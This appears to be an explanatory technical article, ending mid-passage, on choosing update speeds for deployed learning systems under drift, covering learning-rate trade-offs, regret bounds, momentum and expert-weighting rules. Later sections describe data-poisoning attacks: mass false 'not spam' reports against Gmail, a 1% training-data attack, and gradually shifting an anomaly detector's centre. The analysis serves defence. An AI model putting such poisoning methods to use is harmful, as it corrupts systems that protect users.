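# How fast deployed learning systems should update when their inputs shift or are manipulated

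## What it means for a deployed system to update fast or slowly

A deployed learning system is a program in everyday use whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules, such as a spam filter, recommendation feed, fraud detector or chatbot. Training adjusts numbers inside the program, called weights, which determine its output for a given input. Some operators stop training at release. Others keep training on the data that arrives afterwards, and they must decide how much new data should count relative to earlier data. Update speed is how much of the system's current state new data replaces per unit of time.

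Update speed matters because the data changes over time, which researchers call distribution shift or concept drift. A system that updates too slowly falls behind these changes. A system that updates too fast learns the errors and chance patterns in the latest data, and it gives more influence to anyone who can choose what that data contains. Researchers have measured both failures in spam filtering.

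### A filter that lags and a filter that overreacts

Spammers change their wording in response to filters. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004) describes senders who inserted stray punctuation, hid HTML comments inside words, and padded their messages with common English words to defeat filters that counted words.

In *SpamDam*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a text-message spam filter on a public collection from 2012 and, without updating it, tested it on spam that people had complained about on Twitter and Weibo between 2018 and 2023. The filter caught 99.03% of the spam in held-out messages from the 2012 collection, but between 60% and 83% of the later spam, depending on the quarter.

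That fall overstates the effect of age. The 2012 collection holds only 747 spam messages, all in English, while the later spam comes in dozens of languages. The catch rate also didn't decline steadily: it was 76% in early 2018, 60% in early 2020 and 78% in early 2023. A fairer comparison uses two other filters from the same work that had both trained on social-media spam. On messages from the first quarter of 2023, the filter with data up to the end of 2018 caught 98.28%, and the filter with data up to 2021 caught all of them. The filter that was three years older therefore caught about 1.7 percentage points less, and part of that gap may come from the newer filter's larger training set. The gap is still large in absolute terms. One security vendor blocked more than nine billion spam texts in China in 2022, and 1.7% of that is about 150 million messages.

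A filter that updates too fast makes more errors because some of the labels it learns from are wrong. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) tested the same filter at two learning rates on 80,476 emails. The filter adds up a weight for each four-character fragment in a message and adjusts those weights after every labelled example. Web volunteers supplied the labels, about 5.2% of which were wrong at random. The filter's average error was 3.61% at a learning rate of 0.01 and 1.26% at 0.001. Nobody knows the true class of every message, so Cormack and Kołcz measured these errors against reference labels that combined the verdicts of many filters, which could favour filters that resemble the majority. Against labels that the evaluation's organisers had carefully assigned, the errors were 4.27% and 2.13%, a slightly smaller gap in the same direction.

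The faster setting can be suitable when labels are reliable. Cormack and Mojdeh, in *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, report that filters of this type do best when the labels are right and very poorly when the labels are noisy, unless somebody lowers the learning rate or makes a similar adjustment. They set their own filter's learning rate to 0.004 when a user supplied the labels and to 0.0005 when another spam filter did.

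### The running example

A single number is enough to show the mechanics. Suppose a system estimates one quantity, say the percentage of emails mentioning a parcel that are spam, and revises the estimate whenever an observation arrives:

new estimate = old estimate + γ × (observation − old estimate)

The term in brackets is the latest error. The learning rate γ (gamma) is the fraction of that error that one update corrects. At γ = 0 the estimate never changes, and at γ = 1 it equals the last observation.

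An observation enters the estimate with weight γ, and each later update multiplies that weight by 1 − γ, so after k more updates the weight is γ(1 − γ)^k. It shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. The most recent 1/γ observations carry a little under two-thirds of the total weight, so 1/γ is a fair measure of memory length. The memory is about 100 observations long at γ = 0.01 and about 10 at γ = 0.1.

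The half-life also describes how quickly the estimate catches up after a change. If the true value jumps and then stays constant, each update closes a fraction γ of the remaining gap, so (1 − γ)^n of the gap is left after n updates. For small γ, the gap halves after about 0.69/γ updates (0.69 ≈ ln 2), which is about 69 updates at γ = 0.01 and about 7 at γ = 0.1.

Both measures count observations, so the clock time depends on how fast observations arrive. With γ = 0.01, the half-life is about 100 minutes at 1,000 labelled messages a day and about a week at ten a day.

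The formula 1/γ is exact for the one-number rule but only a rough guide for anything larger, including real filters. In Cormack and Kołcz's experiment, one labelled email adjusts the weights of all the fragments it contains at once, so even a tiny learning rate can change that email's score a great deal.

### Learning rate, memory length and time between releases

In the running example, γ sets both the learning rate and the memory length. Most deployed systems control these separately and have a third control for when users receive the result.

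Memory length is roughly how many past observations still influence the system. It can be set separately from how often the system refits. *Relaxed Online SVMs* describes a filter that its designers tested in a 2007 spam evaluation. The filter fits a boundary between spam and legitimate mail to a sliding window of recent messages, and it refits less often than the standard method does. An engineer could change the length of the window without changing the refitting schedule, or the reverse. A system with a long memory can also stay current. The newest filter of Li and colleagues caught every spam text from early 2023 with the 2012 messages still in its training data. Deleting old data from the older filters would not have given them the new data they lacked.

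The remaining control is the time between released checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights that engineers can test, release or restore. *Detecting Spammers via Aggregated Historical Data Set* (2012) varied the equivalent interval for four methods that sort mail senders into blacklists and whitelists. As the time between list updates grew, all four methods got worse at about the same rate, almost entirely by missing more spam, because a new spammer could send freely until the next update. The share of legitimate senders wrongly blocked barely changed.

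A system can be fast in one of these settings and slow in another. A spam filter that trains at γ = 0.1 after every message has a memory of about ten messages. If it reaches its users only once a month, they spend thirty days with a filter that reflects little more than the last ten messages before it was saved, so it is both noisy and out of date. An operator could also release every hour but fit each release to a sliding window of five years. The latest hour would then make up only about one part in 43,800 of the data, and a change in the spam would take months to show.

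Release schedules vary widely, and operators of some products ship new weights several times a day. Updates also need not follow a fixed schedule. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares three policies for malware detectors: never retrain, retrain at regular intervals, and retrain only when a drift detector raises an alarm. The last policy is meant to save computation, but it works only as well as the drift detector can distinguish real changes from chance variation.

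### Drift, jumps, noise and manipulation

A change in the data can affect which inputs arrive, the right answer for a given input, or both. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, write the first as a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs, and the second as a change in P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. An increase in emails about parcels is a change in P(x). If the same parcel email used to be spam and is now usually genuine, P(y|x) has changed, and a spam filter must unlearn its old answer. Fernando and Komninos mention a weighted mix of old and new data as a remedy when there is too little new data to rebuild the model from scratch. The running example uses such a mix, with γ as the weight on the new data.

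Changes also differ in how they unfold. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) cites the shift in consumer behaviour during the Covid-19 pandemic as an example of sudden drift, which it distinguishes from gradual change and from patterns that recur. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) notes that spam topics follow the seasons. A long memory helps with such recurring patterns because last December's messages are useful again this December.

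*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) does not count one-off outliers or random noise as drift. But an operator sees only samples, and must infer from them whether the underlying pattern has changed. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) describes separating true drift from noise as a particular difficulty for spam filters.

Four streams show why the difference between fast and slow updating matters. Each gives the share of parcel emails that users report as spam on six successive days. The system starts with an estimate of 60% and updates it once a day.

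| Stream | Reported share, days 1 to 6 (%) | True share on day 6 (%) | Estimate at γ = 0.1 | Estimate at γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | 60, 58, 56, 54, 52, 50 | 50 | 57.4 | 59.7 |
| Abrupt shift | 60, 60, 60, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 49.2 | 58.8 |
| Random noise | 60, 60, 60, 20, 60, 60 | 60 | 56.8 | 59.6 |
| Manipulation | 60, 60, 60, 20, 20, 20 | 60 | 49.2 | 58.8 |

In the gradual stream, a courier is moving its customers to email notices, so genuine parcel emails become more common each day. Both estimates lag, the slower one by more, and a steady rate high enough to keep up is sensible. In the abrupt stream, a large retailer begins to email delivery notices on day 4. Even γ = 0.1 is far too slow here, and the operator would do better to raise the rate for a few days or discard the older data. In the noisy stream, only a few parcel emails arrived on day 4 and most happened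 to be genuine, so a low rate is right.

In the last stream, the spam stays the same, but a spammer with many accounts has been marking their own messages as legitimate since day 4. The reported numbers are identical to those of the abrupt shift, so no rule based only on these numbers can respond correctly to both. The operator needs other information, especially who sent the reports.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that spammers made at least four large attempts to shift Gmail's classifier between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". Bursztein gives no figure for how far the classifier moved. He recommends limiting how much of the training data a small group of users can supply, and comparing each new classifier with its predecessor on the same traffic before launch. That comparison requires a pause between training and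 release. Without limits on who supplies the training data, a small amount of hostile data can be enough to ruin a filter. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make one widely known filter useless.

A spam filter should update quickly to keep up with spammers who reword their messages, but slowly to resist those who file false reports. Rewording changes the real pattern of spam, which a filter can track better if it updates faster. False reports are a form of poisoning that works through the updates, so faster updating lets them corrupt the filter sooner.

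### Changing the weights and adding notes

A chatbot can appear to learn without any change to its weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the publication Transformer, explains that developers freeze a frontier model's weights once they deploy it. The chatbot seems to remember a user because the software stores earlier conversations in a separate database and adds the relevant text to the input. Web search similarly adds text to the input. The added text can change the next answer immediately, but the effect ends when the text is removed.

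Weight updates are harder to confine. The article warns that if every piece of user feedback changed a model's weights, malicious users could steer it towards racist output, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget parts of its original training. Google's Titans architecture is an intermediate design that keeps the main network frozen but attaches a small memory module that changes its own weights during use. From here on, "updating" means changing weights unless the text says otherwise, so Titans counts as an updating system. A chatbot with frozen weights has an update speed of zero between releases and changes only when the developer replaces the checkpoint.

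### Regret, closed loops and structured models

The usual score for comparing update speeds is regret, the learner's total loss minus the loss of some benchmark. Let the loss on each day be the squared distance between the estimate held that morning and the true share. On the abrupt stream, the learner with γ = 0.1 accumulates a loss of 3,946. The best single fixed estimate, 40%, accumulates 2,400, so the learner's static regret is 1,546. Dynamic regret uses a benchmark that always matches the true share and therefore has no loss, so the learner's dynamic regret is the full 3,946. With γ = 0.01, dynamic regret is higher, at 4,705. On the manipulated stream, the slow learner does better, with a dynamic regret below 1 compared with 74 for the fast learner. The operator cannot compute either figure at the time, because the false reports conceal the true share.

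A learner that looks unstable can also have lower regret than steadier ones. Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift*, simulated a learner with two weights whose target jumped every 100 steps, at learning rates of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The path at 0.1 was the most erratic but had the lowest regret, because it reached each new target soonest. That rate was still below the point where updates overshoot so far that the errors grow.

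In those simulations the target moved regardless of what the learner did. In a closed loop, by contrast, the system's outputs change the data it later learns from. Cormack and Mojdeh's filter worked in a closed loop because its scores selected its training data. It put the messages it was least sure about into a separate folder, and the user labelled the messages there, 3,843 out of 266,424.

Proofs about regret and about closed loops mostly concern structured models, whose form is known in advance. In the standard case, linear regression, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and only the weights are unknown. Fahrbach and colleagues derive the best learning rate schedule for this case. For neural networks, where the loss can have many local minima, they redefine regret using the slope of the loss at the learner's current weights. A network at a poor local minimum scores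 well by this measure, even if far better weights exist. A bound on the slope is therefore a much weaker guarantee than a bound on the distance from the best model.

Anyone who sets an update speed needs to know which speed gives the lowest regret for a given amount of drift and noise. They also need to know which speed is safe when some of the data comes from people who want to manipulate the system, or from the consequences of its own outputs. Finally, they need to know which guarantees for structured models also hold for neural networks.

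## Theory of tracking a target that drifts

In the running example, the best learning rate depends on how fast the true value moves and how noisy each observation is. Lag and noise each cause an error that has a simple formula, and the best rate minimizes the sum of the two errors.

### Lag and noise in the running example

Suppose the true value rises by a fixed amount Δ at every step, and each update closes a fraction γ (the learning rate) of the gap between the estimate and the true value. Once the gap is constant, each update must raise the estimate by Δ. This means γ × gap = Δ, so the gap is Δ/γ, and halving the learning rate doubles it.

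Now suppose each observation differs from the true value by a random amount with variance σ². Each update shrinks the variance V already in the estimate by a factor of (1 − γ)² and adds γ²σ² of new variance. These balance when V = (1 − γ)²V + γ²σ², which gives V = γσ²/(2 − γ), or about γσ²/2 when γ is small. The mean squared error is the squared lag plus this variance:

error ≈ Δ²/γ² + γσ²/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best learning rate:

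best γ ≈ (4Δ²/σ²)^(1/3)

At this rate, the squared lag makes up one-third of the error and the noise two-thirds.

For example, a filter might receive 100 labelled parcel emails a day while the true spam share is near 50% and rising by one percentage point a day. Then Δ is 0.01 points per email. Each observation is either 0% (not spam) or 100% (spam), so σ is about 50 points. The best γ is 0.0054, which means a memory of about 184 emails, or just under two days. The estimate then lags by 1.8 points and has a noise error of about 2.6 points, for a combined typical error of 3.2 points.

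The best rate is very different if the true value follows a random walk, where each step is as likely to go up as down, instead of moving steadily. If the steps have variance q, the same balancing argument gives an error of about q/(2γ) + γσ²/2, which is smallest when γ is about √(q/σ²).

The exponents differ because steps in a random walk partly cancel. Over a memory of 1/γ steps, a steadily drifting target moves Δ/γ, so the squared distance is Δ²/γ². For a random walk, the variances of the steps add up, so the expected squared distance is q/γ. Lengthening the memory therefore adds much less error. If the spam share moved by the same 0.01 points per email but in random directions, the best γ would be 0.0002, and the filter should remember about 5,000 emails, or fifty days. To choose between two days and fifty, an operator needs to know both the size of each change and whether the changes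 keep going in the same direction.

### The bound for strongly convex losses

Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, prove a version of this trade-off for systems with many weights. The system learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the slope of the loss on the latest data and moves the weights downhill by γ times that slope. The running example is SGD with half the squared error as its loss. After t updates, and up to a constant factor, the expected squared tracking error is at most

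e^(−γμt/2) × D₀² + Δ²/(γ²μ²) + σ²γ/μ

where D₀ is the initial distance from the best weights. The start-up term, which contains D₀, fades as the system runs. The drift term and the noise term remain however long it runs.

The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The expected loss is μ-strongly convex at every step, meaning that it curves upward in every direction at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature μ. There is then only one best set of weights, and the slope pulls harder the further away the system is.
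- The loss is L-smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most L.
- The squared distance that the best weights move in one step averages at most Δ².
- The noise in the slope averages zero given everything that has happened so far, and its squared size averages at most σ².
- The past fixes where the best weights will be at the next step, before the next observation arrives.
- The learning rate is at most μ/L².

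Neural networks generally violate the assumption of strong convexity. Organised false reports violate the assumption of zero-average noise because they all push in one direction. The setup also assumes that each label arrives before the next update, but real labels can arrive late.

To find the best rate, Sahu and colleagues minimise σ²γ/μ + 4Δ²/(μ²γ²). The minimum is at

γ* = (8Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3)

and the error floor there is 3(Δσ²/μ²)^(2/3). The formula applies only if γ* is below 1/(2L). If the target moves so fast relative to the noise that the formula gives a higher rate, the best permitted rate is 1/(2L) itself. The exponent is the one for steady drift, because the bound has to cover a target that keeps moving in one direction.

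The table works this out for μ = σ = L = 1, at the best rate and at half and double that rate.

| Drift per step (Δ) | Learning rate | Drift term | Noise term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.046 (half) | 0.186 | 0.046 | 0.232 |
| 0.01 | 0.093 (best) | 0.046 | 0.093 | 0.139 |
| 0.01 | 0.186 (double) | 0.012 | 0.186 | 0.197 |
| 0.1 | 0.215 (half) | 0.862 | 0.215 | 1.077 |
| 0.1 | 0.431 (best) | 0.215 | 0.431 | 0.646 |
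| 0.1 | 0.862 (double) | 0.054 | 0.862 | 0.916 |

Ten times as much drift raises the best rate by a factor of about 4.6, not ten. Updating at half the best rate raises the sum by 67%, and updating at double the rate raises it by 42%, so being too slow is the costlier mistake. (The last row is arithmetic only, since 0.862 is above the limit of 0.5.)

Erring on the fast side is safer only if the drift is persistent and the operator's first guess is not already too high. The table adds up terms in an upper bound, which gives drift twice as much weight relative to noise as the running example does, so the bound's best rate is about 26% too high for the one-number problem. Halving that rate, 0.093, increases the actual one-number error by about 20%, while doubling it increases the error by about 65%. Under a random walk, either halving or doubling the true best rate increases the error by about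 25%.

When drift is small relative to noise, it also helps to start with a high learning rate and then lower it. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, identified this "low drift-to-noise regime" and showed that a step-decay schedule, which lowers the rate in stages, tracks the target more efficiently there. In Sahu and colleagues' version, the rate starts at 1/(2L), and each later stage uses the midpoint between the previous rate and γ*. With Δ = 0.01 and a starting squared error of 10,000, their schedule has four stages and takes 88 updates. At a constant γ*, the start-up term takes about 241 updates to fall to the error floor. This supports briefly raising the rate after an abrupt shift, when the system is again far from its target.

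Another of their bounds holds with high probability instead of on average. It replaces the single drift limit Δ with a sum over past movements in which older movements count exponentially less, so a burst of drift in the distant past has almost no effect on the guarantee.

### What momentum does to tracking

Many training programs add momentum, which means each update also repeats a fraction β of the previous one, commonly β = 0.9. Momentum averages out some of the noise, but when the target changes direction, the repeated part of the update still points the old way.

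Sahu and colleagues find the same three terms for SGD with momentum, but with penalties that grow as β approaches 1. At β = 0.9, the start-up term is 100 times larger and the noise term ten times larger. The proof also requires a learning rate of at most μ(1 − β)²/(4L²), which is 0.0025 when μ = L = 1. A rate that low makes the drift term very large. They also prove that for any momentum method with a fixed β and a similar limit on its learning rate, some sequence of shifts keeps it away from the target for at least on the order of κ/(1 − β) updates after each shift, where κ = L/μ is the ratio of the loss's greatest curvature to its least. With κ = 10 and β = 0.9, that is on the order of 100 updates.

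Much of this penalty comes from the limit on the learning rate. Momentum repeats the effect of each observation at strength β, then β², and so on, which gives an effective learning rate of γ/(1 − β), or ten times γ at β = 0.9. In the one-number example with steady drift, momentum lags by (1 − β)Δ/γ, the same lag as plain SGD at the effective rate. The proofs require the effective rate to fall as β rises, which is enough by itself to produce a delay of κ/(1 − β).

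Simulations by Sahu and colleagues fit this reading. They compared plain SGD with heavy-ball, the standard form of momentum, when tracking a 100-dimensional target that moved 0.01 per step in random directions.

| Method | γ | Effective rate | Error, σ² = 0.1 | Error, σ² = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.528 | 4.112 |
| Heavy-ball, β = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.504 | 4.022 |
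| Heavy-ball, β = 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.497 | 3.899 |
| Heavy-ball, β = 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 5.172 | 40.666 |

Momentum looks about ten times worse than plain SGD at the same γ, but the two methods are nearly equal at the same effective rate. Noise explains the size of the deterioration, although Sahu and colleagues attribute it to lag. If the loss has a curvature of 1 in all 100 directions, noise alone would give heavy-ball momentum a squared error of about 41 at β = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and σ² = 0.8, and the simulation gave 40.7.

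The plain SGD results from the same simulations also show the trade-off between lag and noise. At σ² = 0.1, the error was lowest at a learning rate of 0.05 (0.288, compared with 1.036 at 0.01 and 0.528 at 0.10). At σ² = 0.8, it was lowest at a rate of 0.01 (1.305, compared with 2.020 at 0.05 and 4.112 at 0.10).

The main risk for an operator is changing the update speed by accident. An engineer who turns on momentum of 0.9 and leaves γ unchanged makes the system update ten times as fast. Sahu and colleagues also suggest clearing the accumulated momentum when new slopes repeatedly conflict with it, though they have not analysed how well that works.

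### Learning rates that rise with the shift

A constant rate suits constant drift. If drift comes and goes, the best rate should change with it, and Fahrbach and colleagues work out how for linear regression. Their algorithm keeps a running estimate v of its squared tracking error. After each shift, v increases by an amount that depends on the size of the shift, and after each update it falls. The learning rate is

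vB / ((d + 1)v + σ²d)

up to a fixed maximum, where B is the number of examples in each update and d is the number of weights. When v is large compared with the noise, most of the error in the latest data comes from being in the wrong place, so the system should move a long way. When v is small, most of the error is noise, and the system should barely move.

In one illustration, d and B are both 100, σ is 2 and the maximum rate is 0.1. The rate stays at the maximum while v is above about 0.45 and falls to about 0.024 at v = 0.1. When the target jumps every 40 steps, the rate returns to a high value at each jump and then declines until the next. Without any shift, the rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, the usual schedule for a fixed target.

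The same idea explains why the most erratic path had the lowest regret in their two-weight simulation, where the target jumped along a spiral. In the 100 steps between jumps, a rate of 0.003 leaves about 74% of the gap, 0.01 leaves 37%, 0.03 leaves 5%, and 0.1 leaves almost none.

For convex losses in general, Fahrbach and colleagues derive two thresholds for the learning rate, both of which rise with the size of the shift. The system raises its rate if the rate is below the lower threshold, reduces it if it is above the upper one, and otherwise leaves it alone. For strongly convex losses, their upper and lower bounds on regret differ only in constants. Their non-convex analysis, which covers neural networks, uses the weaker, slope-based form of regret. There, the recommended rate rises with both the size of the shift and the system's current loss.

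All of these schedules depend on the size of the shift, which an operator rarely knows. Fahrbach and colleagues suggest estimating it from how far the system's weights have moved recently. But weights also move because of noise, and they move more at a higher learning rate. A noisy period could therefore be mistaken for a shift, which would raise the rate and make the next estimate larger still.

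### Regret against a moving benchmark

The formulas so far assume that the noise is random. Online convex optimization instead allows any sequence of convex losses, even one chosen to be difficult, and measures performance by regret, the learner's total loss minus that of a benchmark. Martin Zinkevich introduced dynamic regret in 2003. Its general form allows any sequence of settings as the benchmark, and the guarantee depends on the path length P, the total distance the benchmark moves.

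*On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) gives the best achievable rates over T rounds. For convex losses, dynamic regret grows as √(T(1 + P)). For strongly convex losses, it grows as T^(1/3)P^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and a constant. If the benchmark drifts steadily by Δ per round, P is ΔT, and the strongly convex regret per round is proportional to Δ^(2/3). The error floor of Sahu and colleagues has the same exponent, although they derive it from a different kind of argument. In both cases, the average error stops falling unless the drift slows.

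Wang and colleagues warn that a moving benchmark that picks the best setting for each round separately can encourage overfitting to sampling noise in individual losses. In the parcel example, this benchmark would predict 100% for each spam email and 0% for each genuine one, and no operator would want a filter that tried to match those predictions.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2015) limit change with a variation budget V. They find the largest change in the loss of any possible setting between each pair of consecutive rounds, and the sum of these changes can't exceed V. Their method runs ordinary gradient descent for a fixed number of rounds, then discards what it has learned and starts again. As Fahrbach and colleagues describe it, the restart interval should be (T/V)^(2/3).

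That exponent comes from balancing two sources of regret. If the system restarts every n rounds, each restart adds about √n in regret while the system relearns, and T/n restarts add T/√n in total. Within each interval, regret is measured against a fixed setting that goes out of date, and this adds at most about nV over all the intervals. The two terms are equal when n^(3/2) = T/V. Over a million rounds, the system should therefore restart every 10,000 rounds if the budget V is 1, and every 100 rounds if it is 1,000. This is the same compromise between noise and lag, with the restart interval as the memory length.

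*Discounted Adaptive Online Learning* (Zhang, Bombara and Yang, 2024) describes restarts and gradual forgetting with one formula, in which each round multiplies the importance of all earlier losses by a discount factor λ. A factor of 0 causes a restart, and a constant factor slightly below 1 makes old losses fade gradually. For a constant λ, gradient descent with a constant learning rate proportional to √(1 − λ²) has the best possible worst-case regret, up to a constant factor. The effective memory is about 1/(1 − λ²) rounds, or about 100 rounds for λ = 0.995.

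The best rate in this setting is therefore proportional to one over the square root of the memory length. In the running example it was one over the memory length. The rates differ because the squared error in the running example is curved, which pulls a distant estimate back more strongly, while a general convex loss may have no curvature. Zhang and colleagues also point out that gradient descent at a constant rate gradually forgets its starting point along with the old data. They propose an algorithm that forgets only the data, which would suit a system whose starting weights come from extensive earlier training.

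Herbster and Warmuth's fixed-share rule, from their 1998 work on tracking the best expert, sets the weights in a system that combines several predictors, called experts. After every round, the rule multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η sets how strongly losses count. It then takes a small fraction α of each expert's weight and divides it equally among the others.

The sharing step speeds up recovery after a change. Suppose there are two experts, η is 0.5, and one expert's daily loss has been 1 unit higher than the other's for 100 days. Without sharing, the worse expert's relative weight has fallen to e^(−50). If the experts then swap places, it needs another 100 days to catch up. With α = 0.01, its weight never falls below 1%, and it catches up in about ten days. A larger α allows faster switching but permanently gives more weight to poor experts, so α plays the same role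 as γ in the running example.

### When nobody knows how fast the target will drift

The best learning rate, restart interval and sharing fraction all depend on how much the target will move. When that is unknown, a system can run several learners with different memory lengths and give more weight to those with low recent loss.

The usual guarantee for such a system is interval regret, also called adaptive regret, which compares the system with the best fixed setting on every stretch of time. *Adaptive Gradient Methods with Local Guarantees* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses an example to show why low static regret, which is regret over the whole period, is not enough. The loss is (x + 1)² for the first half of the period and (x − 1)² for the second, so the right answer changes from −1 to 1. The best fixed answer is 0, which has a loss of 1 in each of the T rounds. A learner that averages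 all past data does about as well as this fixed answer, so its static regret is close to zero even though its total loss is about T. A learner with low interval regret has to do well in each half, and its total loss grows only as log T.

SAMUEL, the method Lu and colleagues propose, divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and starts a new learner at the beginning of each block. One block of each length is active in every round, so a million rounds require about 21 learners at a time, instead of one for every possible starting point. The system's output is a weighted average of the learners' outputs. A learner gains weight when its loss is lower than the system's and loses weight when it is higher. After an abrupt shift, the learners on short blocks are soon training only on new data, so they do better and gain weight. If the new pattern lasts, the learners on longer blocks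 catch up and are less affected by noise.

Lu and colleagues tested this on an image classifier, replacing its five categories with five others late in training, and reported better accuracy than with well-tuned standard schedules. The guarantee covers only convex losses, so it does not explain that result for a neural network. *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift* (Srikanth and Aggarwal, 2026) uses a related method with several memory lengths for a class of neural networks.

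Wang and colleagues showed in September 2026 that optimal interval regret does not guarantee optimal dynamic regret. Researchers had often assumed it did, because a system that does well over every interval should also follow a moving target. The counterexample consists of convex losses and a sequence of decisions that meets the optimal interval guarantee on every interval but has dynamic regret of at least order P^(2/5)T^(3/5), compared with the optimal order of √(TP).

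Wang and colleagues show that any proof that derives a dynamic regret bound from the interval regret guarantee alone amounts to dividing time into intervals and replacing the moving benchmark with a fixed one on each. Using more intervals makes the fixed benchmarks closer to the moving one, but it also adds more regret terms to the total. With B intervals, either the total regret from the intervals is at least of order √(TB) or the error from fixing the benchmarks is at least of order T(P/B)², and no choice of B makes both quantities small enough.

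The gap between the two orders grows slowly. Their ratio is (T/P)^(1/10), which is about 4 for a million rounds (T) and a path length (P) of 1, ignoring constants. For strongly convex losses, the exponent is 1/15 and the ratio is about 2.5. The result shows that decisions consistent with the guarantee can perform this badly, but it does not show that SAMUEL or any other particular algorithm does.

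Whether optimal interval regret implies optimal dynamic regret depends partly on the shape of the set of permitted settings. The counterexample for convex losses uses a ball. The implication does hold when a system distributes weight among a fixed list of experts and its loss is linear in those weights, and Wang and colleagues extend this result to other sets with flat faces. They repair the general case by running an interval-regret algorithm on a larger ball with modified losses, then moving each decision to the nearest permitted setting. An operator who chooses among a few existing filters may therefore be able to rely on an interval guarantee, but one who tunes continuous weights may need the modified algorithm.

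### A simulation in which slower rates won

The theory so far suggests that drift calls for faster updating. A simulation in Wang (2026), *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, seems to contradict this. Five models each predicted a probability, and the system combined their predictions using weights that it updated after every round. Under standard theory, the recommended learning rate is η* = √(ln 5/T), about 0.04 for 1,000 rounds. Wang tested that rate, half of it and double it, averaging the results over ten runs.

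The table gives regret against the best fixed weighting, divided by √T, for 1,000 rounds.

| Drift in the models' quality | η*/2 | η* | 2η* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, halfway through | 0.022 | 0.062 | 0.159 |
| Gradual | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.085 |
| Recurring | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.023 |

The slowest rate had the lowest regret in every case, apart from a tie with η* under gradual drift over 100 rounds. Wang attributes this partly to the fixed benchmark, which is itself a poor choice under drift. But if all three rates were tested on the same losses, the benchmark can't explain the ranking, because the same benchmark loss is subtracted from each rate's total. The slower learner therefore had a lower total loss, and a moving benchmark would rank the rates in the same order. The fixed benchmark does affect comparisons between types of drift. As Wang notes, recurring drift looks easy because a fixed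 weighting does fairly well when the changes average out.

A better explanation is that this learning rate does not control memory length. In the running example, raising γ makes old observations fade sooner. In Wang's system, each model's weight depends on η times the sum of all its past contributions, and these never fade, so raising η only gives past winners more weight. When the models' quality reverses halfway through, the sums take roughly the whole second half to return to zero at any η, and a higher η puts more weight on the wrong models throughout that time. A low η keeps the weights closer to equal, which is a reasonable compromise when the best models are about to become the worst. Adding the sharing step from Herbster and Warmuth's rule would let the system recover much sooner, but Wang did not test it.

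The simulation is small and compares only three rates, all within a factor of four. It still shows that the advice to update faster under drift does not apply to every system. Updating faster helps by shortening the system's memory, so a higher learning rate helps only where it makes old data count for less.

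## Theory of attackers and strategic users

The tracking formulas assume that errors in the data average to zero, but the errors an attacker introduces do not. Strategic users change their behaviour after learning how the system reacts. Updating slowly protects against some attackers and strategic users but only delays others.

### Bursts and lasting attacks

Suppose 60% of parcel emails are spam and the running estimate is correct. A spammer then files k false reports in a row, each marking a spam email as legitimate. Each report enters the running example as 0%, which is B = 60 points below the truth. Every update closes a fraction γ of the distance that remains, so the burst moves the estimate by

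B(1 − (1 − γ)^k)

The table gives the result for a burst of 50 reports.

| Learning rate (γ) | Movement after 50 reports (points) | Honest reports needed to undo half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.7 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 23.7 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 2.9 | 693 |

A low rate greatly reduces the peak error but makes the error last longer. An input's weights across all later updates add up to one, so each false report causes 60 points of error in total, whatever the value of γ. If harm is proportional to error, slow updating spreads the harm over time without reducing it. Slow updating helps a lot when large errors do disproportionate harm. For example, the total squared error from this burst is about a quarter as large at γ = 0.01 as at γ = 0.1.

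A lasting attacker supplies a share s of all reports for as long as the system runs. This moves the average input sB away from the truth, and the estimate settles at that shifted average at any learning rate. With 5% of the reports, the spammer lowers the estimate by three points. At 1,000 reports a day, half of that shift happens in less than two hours at γ = 0.01 and in about 17 hours at γ = 0.001. The extra time helps only if somebody is checking the system. The slower system also takes longer to recover after the operator blocks the attacker, unless the operator restores an earlier checkpoint.

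### A filter that rejects distant points

A percentage can't go below zero, which limits how far any one report can move the estimate. Many other quantities have no such bound, so engineers often make a system ignore any input farther than some distance r from its current estimate, called the centre. An attacker can still move the centre by sending inputs slightly less than r away from it.

Kloft and Laskov analysed this attack on a program that guards a web server in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012). The program represents each request as a point, keeps the average of past normal requests as its centre, and raises an alarm for any request more than a distance r from that centre. It learns only from the requests it accepts. The attacker wants the program to accept an exploit that lies farther than r from the centre. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker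 knows the algorithm and its current state, and can add data but not alter existing data.

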